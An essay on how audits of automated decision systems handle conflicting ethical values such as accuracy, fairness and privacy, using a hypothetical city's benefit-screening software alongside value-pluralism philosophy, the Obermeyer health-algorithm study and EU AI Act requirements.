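# Conflicting Ethical Values in Audits of Automated Decision Systems

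## What an audit checks and where values enter

An automated decision system is software that, together with the data and people around it, makes or influences decisions about individuals. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to sort job applicants, and governments to choose which benefit claims to check again. An audit systematically checks one of these systems against a stated standard and reports the findings. In *Auditer l'IA*, a review of the book *Auditing AI*, Guillaud (2026) writes that audits have become the main way to regulate AI and warns that they may end up as the only one.

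The standard usually contains several values, which may include accuracy, fairness, privacy and explanation, and a change that improves a system on one can make it worse on another. An auditor may then face a system that no adjustment could make fully meet the standard. What should the audit test in that case, who should choose among the imperfect versions, and what can the auditor honestly report?

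The word "steers" in the definition covers many real cases. In October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told an MP that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true. But a model that picks which files a civil servant opens affects who has to answer questions about their claim, so it counts as an automated decision system even if it never stops a payment.

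Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, also define the system broadly. Their definition, taken from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, includes the model, the code, the input data and the whole environment of use. Their reason is that most serious errors come from flaws in the requirements people set for the system, which a check of the code alone would miss.

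### Who audits, and what they look at

The vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far the auditee fulfils the criteria, which allows for partial fulfilment. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. The standard is the set of principles, rules or laws that the audit checks against, and it may come from legislation, a published norm or the auditee's own policies. A criterion is a testable requirement derived from a value in the standard. For example, the value "respect privacy" could lead to the criterion "delete every applicant's file after two years", which an auditor can test by checking whether the files are gone.

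In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add that an assessment counts as an audit only if its purpose, stated or implicit, is accountability, meaning that it should inform some consequential judgement about the system. They left out academic papers that studied fairness in the abstract.

Writers on auditing generally agree that an auditor should be independent, but they disagree about what counts as independent. ISO defines an internal audit as one that an organisation conducts on itself or has others conduct on its behalf, and an external audit as one conducted by an interested party, such as a customer, or by an independent body or regulator. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship to the audit target as an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to hire. A certification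 firm working for a fee is therefore external under ISO's definition but internal under theirs. Mökander and colleagues set a weaker standard than either, asking only that the audit run outside the auditee's regular chain of command, which a special unit within a large organisation could do.

The labels matter less than the trade-off between access to information and distance from the auditee. A hired auditor can usually see documents and talk to engineers, but the auditee often selects and pays that auditor. An uninvited auditor can choose any target but struggles to get information and may face retaliation after publishing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. It also describes external audit reports as objective, which seems generous given that external auditors often have to work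 with whatever data they can gather. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as integrated wholes, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

Auditors also differ in what they examine. In a code audit, they read the program itself, which few outsiders get the chance to do. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which was based on a partial codebase of the social network, notes that the vast majority of empirical platform audits infer behaviour from outputs instead.

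An output audit feeds a system inputs, or collects what it produces, and looks for patterns. An early example concerned SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from the search results and compiled data on the pattern, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". The rivals didn't need access to the code, but auditing outputs shows what a system does and much less about why.

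Audits of effects examine what happens to the people a system affects. Birhane and colleagues describe one in which researchers held workshops with front-line staff and with families affected by child welfare algorithms. The families knew things that neither the code nor a table of outputs would have contained. Audits of code, outputs and effects are complementary, and a system could easily pass one and fail another.

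### A city that screens benefit applications

In a hypothetical example, a city receives 10,000 applications for income support a year and cannot investigate them all. It has bought software, trained on records of past investigations, that gives each application a risk score. Applications that score above a threshold go to an investigator, who asks for documents and calls landlords and employers. The city makes no payment on these applications until the investigator has finished, which takes six weeks on average.

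Suppose that 1,000 of the applications are faulty, meaning that they contain a false or missing statement that would change the payment, whether by design or by mistake. The other 9,000 are in order, and their authors are the honest applicants. The software sorts them like this:

| | Faulty | Honest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
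| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A real city could fill in the second row only by investigating a sample of the applications its software had not selected. One in ten is also a high share, chosen to keep the numbers round. The British department estimates benefit fraud at 2.2%, which does not include honest mistakes.

The city council has adopted a charter of five values for the system. The city is the auditee, and the charter is the standard.

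The charter first calls for the system to find faulty applications, because the 400 that slip through cost money meant for people who qualify. It also calls for the city to spare honest applicants, 900 of whom are flagged and wait six weeks for money they are entitled to and probably need for rent. Equal treatment is a concern because the software was trained on past investigations, so if investigators used to look harder at some districts, it may do the same. (The MP who questioned the British department asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, but the answer recorded by UK Parliament contains none.) Privacy is at stake for all 10,000 applicants, since the software processes everyone's income, household and address to pick out 1,500. Anyone it flags should get reasons they can understand and contest.

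Claimants and courts have raised the same concerns. IBTimes UK lists bias, transparency and stress for claimants among the worries about the British trial. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement challenged the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant, and the High Court found it unconstitutional and invalid. The Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the government's appeal, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

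### Checking a system against chosen principles

An audit of the city against its charter would be an example of what Mökander and colleagues call ethics-based auditing, a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a piece of software. The principles they have in mind concern what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. They chose "ethics-based" over "ethical" because the term describes what the auditor checks against, without implying that the auditor or the result is good.

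In the Oxford thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) bases the case for such audits on three ideas: regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, attention to ethics at the design stage prevents some harms, and an auditor who is independent of the auditee will judge more objectively.

The main limit is already there in the definition. The audit checks consistency with principles that somebody chose beforehand. Imagine a second city, with the same software and a charter of one line: "Find every faulty application." That city could set the threshold to zero, investigate all 10,000 applicants, leave every one of them without money for weeks, and pass. Mökander and colleagues are open about this. They write that such auditing is not morally good in itself, and they require the chosen principles to be coherent and justifiable, a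 condition that puts much of the moral work outside the audit. (Whether auditors should accept the auditee's principles at all is a dispute about choosing the standard.)

When a standard contains several values, the limit also applies to the balance between them. Mökander and colleagues accept that there is more than one legitimate ethical end and that putting principles into practice often means trading one off against another. An audit cannot guarantee that the balance is justifiable, but it can include the handling of trade-offs in its criteria and check whether the auditee identified, evaluated and communicated them. In the first city, the auditor could ask for the minutes of the meeting at which the council discussed how many honest applicants it was willing to delay. If no such meeting took place, the auditor can report that as a finding without holding any view on the right number.

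*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of how auditors examine software used on DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. According to research it cites, an audit could satisfy New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of AI hiring tools, and still be an incomplete assessment of bias.

### Kinds of conflict

People can mean different things when they say that the values in a standard conflict. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, distinguishes three kinds of conflict, using software that gives judges predictions of reoffending as the running example. These distinctions also apply fairly easily to the city.

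A conceptual conflict arises when people interpret the same value differently. One councillor takes the charter's "equal treatment" to mean that the software must not use an applicant's country of birth. She is satisfied, because it does not. Another takes the same phrase to mean that the software must not burden immigrants more than others by any route. He points out that irregular wages and frequent changes of address raise the score and are more common among recent arrivals. Petersen suggests specifying which interpretation is meant, while admitting that this will not always settle the disagreement. Specifying it does tell the auditor what to measure.

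An internal conflict is one between two values on the list. Suppose the vendor offers a version of the software that also reads applicants' bank records. It would still flag 1,500 applications, but 750 of them would be faulty instead of the current 600. The city would find 150 more faulty applications and spare 150 honest people a six-week wait. But it would also read the bank records of 10,000 people, most of whom have done nothing to warrant it. Two of the charter's values favour the new version, and privacy counts against it.

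An external conflict is between a value on the list and one the list leaves out. The charter, for example, doesn't mention speed. If the city had two caseworkers read every file before anyone opened an investigation, fewer honest applicants would be investigated and everyone would get better reasons, but every payment, flagged or not, would take three weeks longer. An auditor who kept strictly to the charter would record an improvement, because the charter has no criterion that would detect the delay. Once the council notices the omission, it can add prompt payment to the charter, which makes the conflict internal. Petersen has seen this happen on ethics councils.

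Petersen also distinguishes superficial from genuine conflicts, a distinction independent of the first. A superficial conflict disappears once people spell out what the values require. For example, the city's vendor objects that giving reasons would force the city to publish the scoring formula, and cheats would then learn to stay under the threshold. But an applicant who wants to contest a flag needs to know which entries in her own file led to it ("the rent you stated differs from your landlord's figure"), and the city can tell her that in a letter without revealing the formula. If the charter's fifth value requires no more than that, the conflict between explaining decisions and finding faulty applications is only superficial.

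The conflict over the bank records is harder to resolve. It too would disappear if "privacy" meant only that the city must store data securely. But suppose the council meant that officials may look into a person's finances only when they have a particular reason to suspect that person. Searching 10,000 accounts to find out whom to suspect violates that rule on any careful interpretation. If no less intrusive source of data would work as well, the conflict is genuine, because the city cannot have the better detection and keep its promise. An auditee can make nearly any conflict look superficial by choosing a weak enough interpretation of the inconvenient value, so the auditor has to ask where an interpretation came from as well as whether it removes the conflict.

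Petersen argues that failing every system in which values conflict would probably mean never using AI at all. It would not solve the city's problem either, because caseworkers who chose files by hand would also miss faulty applications, delay honest people and read private papers.

So the audit needs steps for dealing with conflict, and the usual outline of an audit has few. Birhane and colleagues describe four stages: working out which harms to look for, identifying the standard, analysing the system's performance and communicating the result. When the standard contains several values, more steps are needed between the second stage and the last. Someone chooses the standard, and the auditor turns each value in it into criteria. The auditor measures the available versions of the system against those criteria and separates genuine conflicts from superficial ones. The genuine conflicts need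 to be weighed and then decided by someone with the authority to do so, who may well not be the auditor. The auditor then writes the verdict, including what the city gave up and who decided to give it up.

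## Why there are several legitimate ends

Auditing the city would be simpler if the five values in its charter were all forms of one value. The auditor could then look for the version of the software that produced the most of that value, and could settle the conflict over bank records by calculation. Value monists hold that there is only one basic value and that everything else worth having gets its worth from it. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, none of which explains the others. Both sides accept that many different things are useful, so a long charter is not evidence for either view. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders today, and pluralists disagree about how many basic values there are and which ones.

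### Ends that collide

The best-known case for pluralism is in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin's 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Berlin rejects the old belief that all genuine values must be compatible, if only in a perfect society. He argues that we have no guarantee of this and must rely on ordinary experience, in which people choose between equally ultimate ends and sacrifice some to achieve others. For example, social justice limits individual liberty, and justice can conflict with generosity. He adds that such ends cannot all be measured on one scale, and argues that if they could, we could in principle make our moral choices with a slide rule.

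Experience supports the first part of this better than the second. Values do conflict in practice, but that does not refute monism. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it would face a painful conflict even if health were the only thing that mattered. Berlin also says it is a necessary truth that we cannot have everything, but experience can show only that we have not managed it so far. The city's conflict over bank records might disappear if someone found an equally good and less intrusive source of data. Berlin calls belief in a harmonising formula "demonstrably false" but offers little demonstration. He also blames the belief for mass killing in the name of great ideals, which is more a reason to fear it than to think it untrue. According to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page on *Two Concepts of Liberty*, readers have found parts of the lecture ambiguous or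 inconsistent.

Berlin agrees that society must restrain the liberty of the strong, but he grounds this in justice rather than liberty. He says respect for justice is as basic in people as the desire for liberty. If he is right, "equal treatment" belongs in the council's charter even if it doesn't promote the other four values.

### Several basic duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, had already argued more directly that some moral considerations do not reduce to others. Suppose you could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise to one person or by helping another to whom you had promised nothing. If your only duty were to produce as much good as possible, either choice would be equally right. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, so he concludes that having promised counts for something in itself. He also rejects Kant's view that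 duties such as promise-keeping admit no exceptions for helping people, because he thinks anyone may miss a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident.

Ross lists what he sees as the basic duties, without claiming that the list is complete: keeping promises and telling the truth, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not harming others. He calls them prima facie duties. Each tends to make an act right, and still counts when a weightier duty overrides it. What a person should actually do depends on everything morally significant about the situation.

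A city also stands in several relations to an applicant. It has announced that it will pay people who qualify, which is close to a promise. If it delays an honest applicant's rent money, it harms her, and if the delay was a mistake, it arguably owes her something for it. Ross considers the duty not to harm more stringent than the duty to do good, since we would not normally think it right to steal from one person to give alms to another. On his view, a council that delays payments to 900 honest people to save money for others can't simply subtract the harm from the benefit.

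A monist can reply that breaking a promise damages trust, so the two acts in Ross's example would not do equal good. Ross can stipulate that they would do equal good even when all effects are counted, but then the monist can ask why we should trust intuitions about such an artificial case. Ross can say little in response, since he thinks the general principles are self-evident, like mathematical axioms, and admits that he cannot prove them to a reader who disagrees.

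He claims much less certainty about particular decisions. After studying the situation, a person can reach a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is weightiest, and acting on it means taking a moral risk. A councillor could be sure that both privacy and the interests of honest applicants matter but still be quite unsure about the bank records.

### Regret after the right choice

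Suppose the council rejects the version of the software that reads bank records, and this is the right decision. Each year, 150 honest applicants will wait six weeks for money that they would have received at once under the rejected version. The councillors might make the same choice again and still feel that they had let those people down.

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued for pluralism from the regret that people feel, often reasonably, about choices they know to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), someone who had simply chosen more of a single value over less of it would have nothing to regret. Pluralists can account for the regret because the rejected option may have contained a different kind of value, which the better option does not replace. Stocker's *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1992) maintains that such conflicts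 are common in everyday choice and leave room for a rational ethics.

Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, contrasts two choices. Someone who picks a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one would be silly to regret not getting the medium one. But in an example of Stocker's, a person chooses between the pleasure of lying on a beach and the understanding gained from discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would make for the better day, a person who chooses it gives up an insight that no amount of time in the sun would provide.

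The philosopher Thomas Hurka has a good reply on behalf of monism. If you give ten units of pleasure to one person when you could have given five to another, you have chosen correctly and pleasure is the only value involved, but you can still regret that the second person got nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this regret isn't moral, because on the monist's theory only the total matters morally, and the total is as high as it could be. Heathwood finds a more general weakness in the pluralist argument from regret. Regret seems about as reasonable when the choice is between the pleasure of lying on a beach and the pleasure of discussing philosophy, although only pleasure is at stake. Monists can justify regret over a different kind of pleasure in the same way that pluralists justify regret over a different kind of good.

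Other monists suggest that what we really regret is having to choose at all. But Heathwood points out that we would also like to have both milkshakes, yet nobody who took the large one confuses that wish with regret at not taking the medium one.

Regret is therefore weaker evidence for several basic values than Williams and Stocker supposed. It is better evidence that an outweighed reason can still count. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. An applicant who withdraws her claim cancels the city's reason to pay her promptly. But if the council delays her payment to protect everyone's privacy, privacy only outweighs that reason, and the council might still owe her an apology or an emergency loan. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret a defeated reason. The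 continuing claims of the person who lost out may plausibly provide that step.

Williams also saw that such conflicts cause a problem in logic. Suppose that the city ought to keep bank records private, ought to spare the 150 applicants, and cannot do both. Under one common rule, agglomeration, if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. Under another, "ought implies can", you can do whatever you ought to do. Together the rules imply that the city can do both, which contradicts the supposition. Williams kept both duties and gave up agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that such conflicts are possible but considers giving up agglomeration too crude, and would apply it only where "ought implies can" permits. On either account, a charter is not incoherent merely because its values sometimes collide, but when they do, the auditor should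 not write that the city ought to have done both.

### The strongest case for monism

A utilitarian, for whom well-being is the only basic value, can take everything in the charter seriously. Privacy protects people from blackmail, embarrassment and the misuse of their data, and reasons for a decision help people correct mistakes and plan their lives. The utilitarian can even advise officials never to calculate effects on well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of what makes acts right need not also be a procedure for making decisions. An official who treats privacy as a firm rule may do more for well-being than one who reconsiders it in every case. A monist city, which recognizes only one basic value, might therefore adopt the same charter.

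Monists can also claim to explain more. If a pluralist proposes five basic values, others will naturally ask why these five and not a sixth. Heathwood observes that a pluralist who answers by naming a feature all five share has apparently named the one thing that makes them good, and so has become a monist. Monists can also explain why pluralism is appealing. When something reliably leads to well-being, people may mistakenly come to value it for its own sake.

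Pluralists reply that monists have the same difficulty, since one can equally ask why only well-being should be on the list. The philosopher Patricia Marino, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that explaining things with fewer principles isn't better if there really are several values. Monists also take a risk when they suggest that people mistake means for ends. Heathwood warns that arguments of this type may discredit all intuitions about value, including the intuition that well-being matters.

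A variant of the bank-records case is harder for monism to explain. In this version, the software reads all 10,000 accounts in secret and deletes what it read, no applicant ever finds out, and nobody is worse off as a result. A monist who counts only pleasure and pain has to say that nothing has been lost, but many people would think that the city had wronged the applicants. A monist who defines well-being as getting what one wants has a better answer, because the applicants wanted their accounts to stay private. But people also want things that are bad for them, so this monist probably has to say which desires count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a restriction can bring in a second value. Pluralism seems to fit these judgements better, but it relies on a list of values that it cannot fully explain.

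The auditor does not need to settle the matter, because even a monist auditor has to work with stand-ins that conflict. Nobody can measure the well-being of 10,000 applicants directly, so the auditor measures things such as weeks of delay, money lost and accounts searched. The version of the software that reads bank records would spare honest applicants 150 waits of six weeks, or 900 weeks in total, but it would search 10,000 accounts. Leaving aside the extra faulty applications it finds, a monist should favour it only if having an account searched reduces a person's well-being by less than 0.09 weeks of waiting would, which is about 15 hours. Testing the software cannot supply that figure, so somebody has to estimate it, and two utilitarians could easily arrive at different estimates.

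The monist does believe that a correct figure exists. Many pluralists doubt it, because they consider privacy and prompt payment incommensurable, meaning that the two share no common unit of measurement. That would not make comparison impossible. Williams thought it baseless to assume that people can rationally weigh two considerations only by converting both into a third. (Whether two options can be on a par, comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good, is a further question.)

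### Disagreement, doubt and culture

People often confuse pluralism with claims about disagreement, doubt or culture. An auditor would look for different things depending on which of these claims she accepted. If she accepts pluralism, she expects even a sound decision to involve a loss. She would report the 150 delayed applicants separately from whatever the city gained, and ask what the city did for them.

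The American philosopher John Rawls made a claim about people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that reasonable citizens of a free society will go on disagreeing about fundamental values. Evidence is complex, concepts such as fairness are vague, and people who agree on what matters may weigh it differently because they have lived different lives. All of this could be true if monism were correct. Two utilitarians, one of whom once waited six weeks for rent money, might disagree in good faith about the 15 hours. Conversely, there could be several basic values in a city where everyone agreed on how to rank them. An auditor who took her cue from Rawls would ask how the council settled on its charter and whether it gave the people who lost the argument reasons they could accept as reasonable. She would also be wary of substituting her own ranking. (How institutions should settle such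 disagreements is a separate matter.)

Uncertainty about values doesn't require a second person. A councillor may simply not know whether privacy matters in itself or only because leaks hurt people. An auditor concerned with this kind of doubt would check whether the council recorded how confident it was and whether it can change its mind. A one-year trial on a few hundred volunteers' accounts would be easier to reverse than a permanent search of everyone's. (Moral philosophers also have more formal proposals for deciding under such uncertainty.)

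Relativists hold that values are valid only relative to a culture. A relativist auditor would find out what local people accept and test the system only against that. If the second city's culture approved of investigating everyone, she would have no grounds to object. LibreTexts' *Ethical Pluralism* argues more generally that, under relativism, people who suffer under the dominant group have no objective standpoint from which to complain. A pluralist, by contrast, can say that the second city's charter omits something important, whatever its residents think.

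### How users and practitioners rank the values

Researchers have begun to measure how far people disagree about the values in AI guidelines. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 829 people online: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan application or education, then chose 11 times between two AI systems, each advertised with four of 11 common principles.

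People preferred privacy most, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. But the preferences were fairly mild. The estimates imply that people would choose a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity about 56% of the time.

The ranking also depended on the setting and the country. People imagining a loan application, the setting closest to a claim for benefits, ranked justice and fairness first. In the medical setting, avoiding harm became much more important. Chinese participants gave privacy about a third of the weight it had in the whole sample and ranked justice and fairness highest, whereas Australians gave privacy the most weight. General attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of it made no significant difference.

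Carroll and colleagues grouped participants by their patterns of choice. The largest group, at 47%, showed no clear preference for any principle except a slight one for responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to handle the ethics. But people who rushed through the choices would produce a similar pattern. The descriptions of the principles were also all favourable. The experiment recorded no actual behaviour, and people who say they value privacy often use services that threaten it.

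*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) examines how people who work on AI reason about such choices. It draws on 30-minute interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each interview covered three dilemmas, divided into ten parts. In one dilemma, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children.

Roberts and Zarrin had expected the participants to weigh values such as fairness against performance, but most rarely did. Some reasoned from what the law allows and the customer wants, and one software engineer asked whether OneNote would be at fault if someone used it to map a robbery. Others looked for technical safeguards and human review. A few appealed to morality directly, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." Most participants favoured one of these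 approaches throughout.

The categories are only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and sorting the answers involved a good deal of interpretation. The study quotes one engineering manager to illustrate design-centred reasoning but later describes the same person as consistently focused on the customer. Roberts and Zarrin also summarise a larger 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, in which practitioners were more likely to prioritise fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the American public emphasised safety, privacy and performance.

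These findings are evidence that people disagree, which a monist can accept. A patient who ranks safety first and a borrower who ranks fairness first may both care only about well-being and differ about what threatens it in a hospital or a bank. The interviewees disagreed partly about whose job it is to make ethical decisions, which is a different question from how many values there are. The choice experiment could not have detected values without a common scale, because its statistical model represents each person as adding up the attractions of each system and choosing the one with the higher total.

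Unanimous answers would not have refuted pluralism either. Solidarity may be a basic value even though it came last, and people may all be wrong about what matters. The council can still learn from the results that its own ranking may differ from that of the applicants or of the company that sold it the software. It also should not rely on a ranking that patients gave for medical AI when it decides how to treat people who apply for income support.

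## Choosing the standard the audit applies

So far, the auditor in the example has accepted the council's charter without question. But the second city's one-line charter showed that the choice of standard can determine the audit's verdict before anyone measures anything.

An auditor can take a standard from the audited organization's published principles, from the law, from an outside body that writes ethical or technical standards, or from the people the system affects. These sources overlap, since a council being audited can copy an outside standard into its charter and a legislature can turn one into law. The sources differ mainly in who chose the values and who can change them when they become inconvenient.

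### The auditee's own principles

Mökander and colleagues accept any predefined set of principles that is coherent and justifiable, for largely practical reasons. Researchers use more than six definitions of fairness, some of which are mutually exclusive, and philosophers have not settled how to rank fairness against accuracy. It would be naive to wait for them to agree before building or auditing anything. In the meantime, an organisation that publishes its principles gives the auditor a definite standard to check against, and it can choose principles that suit its work and local law.

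Their criterion requires the auditee to have identified, evaluated and communicated trade-offs. These are three separate tests of how the auditee handled a conflict, and they place almost no limit on what it chose. For the bank records, the auditor would look for a document that identifies the loss of privacy as the drawback of the new version. She would then check whether anyone had compared 150 fewer delays with 10,000 searched accounts, and whether applicants had heard about the choice. A council that did all this and bought the new version would pass, while one that rejected it without any discussion would fail, even if rejecting it was the better decision.

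An organisation that writes its own standard can write one it already meets. Mökander and colleagues call it "ethics shopping" when an organisation mixes and matches principles from different sources to justify its existing behaviour. They count over 75 organisations that have published guidelines, so there are many principles to choose from. A city that wanted the bank records could adopt respectable principles about accuracy and explanation and leave out privacy.

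They reply that ethics-based auditing requires organisations to state their principles clearly and publicly, which exposes their practices to more scrutiny and may discourage shopping. In a follow-up article, Mökander and colleagues also propose that regulators give guidance on conflicts such as the one between accuracy and privacy and punish organisations that publish misleading information, and that an independent body approve the auditing procedures. They compare this to European food labelling, under which a producer may sell food with or without meat but may not label one as the other.

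I think the comparison shows where the reply is weak.

A shopper who dislikes an honest label can buy something else, but an applicant for income support can't apply to another city. Publishing principles helps most when an organisation breaks them, and less when they leave something out. The second city's charter is public and honest. The requirement that principles be justifiable would presumably exclude it, but if the auditee judges what is justifiable, the requirement adds little, and if the auditor does, she is already using a standard other than the auditee's.

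### Certifying the wrong goal

In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu objected in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation" if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective. They call this risk bias laundering, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. Officials turn a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, auditors test the system against that target, and the choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit.

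In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm did not use race, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

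Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm passed when they tested its scores against costs but failed when they tested the same scores against health. They had access that outside auditors rarely get, and could compare the algorithm's inputs and scores with later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. By this measure, the researchers write, "one could call the algorithm unbiased". But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

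Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that kept replacing healthier White patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrongly attribute that increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested different targets separately, by training new models. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions, which is still far below 46.5%.

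Changing the target also made the model worse at identifying expensive patients. Those whom the cost model ranked in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model of chronic conditions. A hospital that wants to reduce spending therefore has some reason to prefer the cost model, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programme existed partly to save money. Cost is clearly the wrong target only if the programme is mainly for the sickest patients.

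The case is strong evidence against accepting a system's technical target without question, but weaker evidence against accepting the auditee's stated purpose. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by asking whether cost was a good measure of them. An auditor who had only the auditee's own words could have asked the same question. The first city's auditor should likewise ask whether the records of past investigations show where the faulty applications are, because they may not. But checking the target against the stated purpose would find nothing wrong in the second city, where the software and the charter have the same bad goal.

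For such cases, Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the auditor would report who selected the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. The auditor could learn most of this from documents and interviews, and might find, for example, that nobody in the city had considered paying for staff to help applicants fill in the form, although some faulty applications are honest mistakes. The test has a similar limit to the trade-off criterion, since a council could consider five alternatives and reject them all for bad reasons.

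### The law

A city can't choose which laws apply to it, though a company sometimes can by moving to a more lenient country, a risk that Mökander and colleagues mention. Legislators also answer to voters, and courts can enforce the laws they pass. An auditor who applies the law therefore has a better answer than most when asked who chose the values she applies.

Legislators sometimes settle a conflict of values themselves. To find out whether its software flags some ethnic groups more often than others, the city may need data on applicants' ethnic origin, which European Union (EU) law specially protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an article on such data to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The article allows organisations to use the data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate.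 The organisation must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias has been corrected, and record why it was needed. An auditor can check these conditions one by one, but the article does not oblige the city to look for bias.

More often, the law requires organisations to record a trade-off and leaves the choice to them. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise for and to describe any trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements. A provider could comply fully with this documentation requirement even if it made a poor trade-off.

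The AI Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, these organisations must describe the context, identify the affected groups, assess the risks and arrange for mitigation and redress. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of a data protection assessment that already meet one of these obligations, and the European Union has told its AI Office to develop a questionnaire to simplify the task. Reusing an assessment saves work, but Mökander and colleagues warn that auditing frameworks that grew out of data regulation tend to cover only certain concerns, such as privacy. An official who started from the city's data protection assessment would probably notice the privacy risk in the bank records sooner than the harm to the 900 honest people waiting for rent money.

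Neither the documentation duty nor the rights assessment applies yet. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
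| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If the city were in the EU and its software counted as high-risk, it could run the version it uses today unchanged until August 2030 without having to meet these duties. Until then, an audit against this law alone would have little to test, though data protection and equality law would still apply.

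### Outside ethical and technical standards

An outside standard comes from someone other than the auditee, and audits that use the same one produce results that anyone can compare. Some of these standards also explain how to handle conflicts between values. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, and PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* reproduces their rule on trade-offs. Under this rule, organisations should identify the values and interests at stake, acknowledge any conflict openly, and evaluate the trade-off by the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. They should explain and document the decision and keep reviewing it, and the decision-maker must be accountable for it. If they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not proceed with the system in that form.

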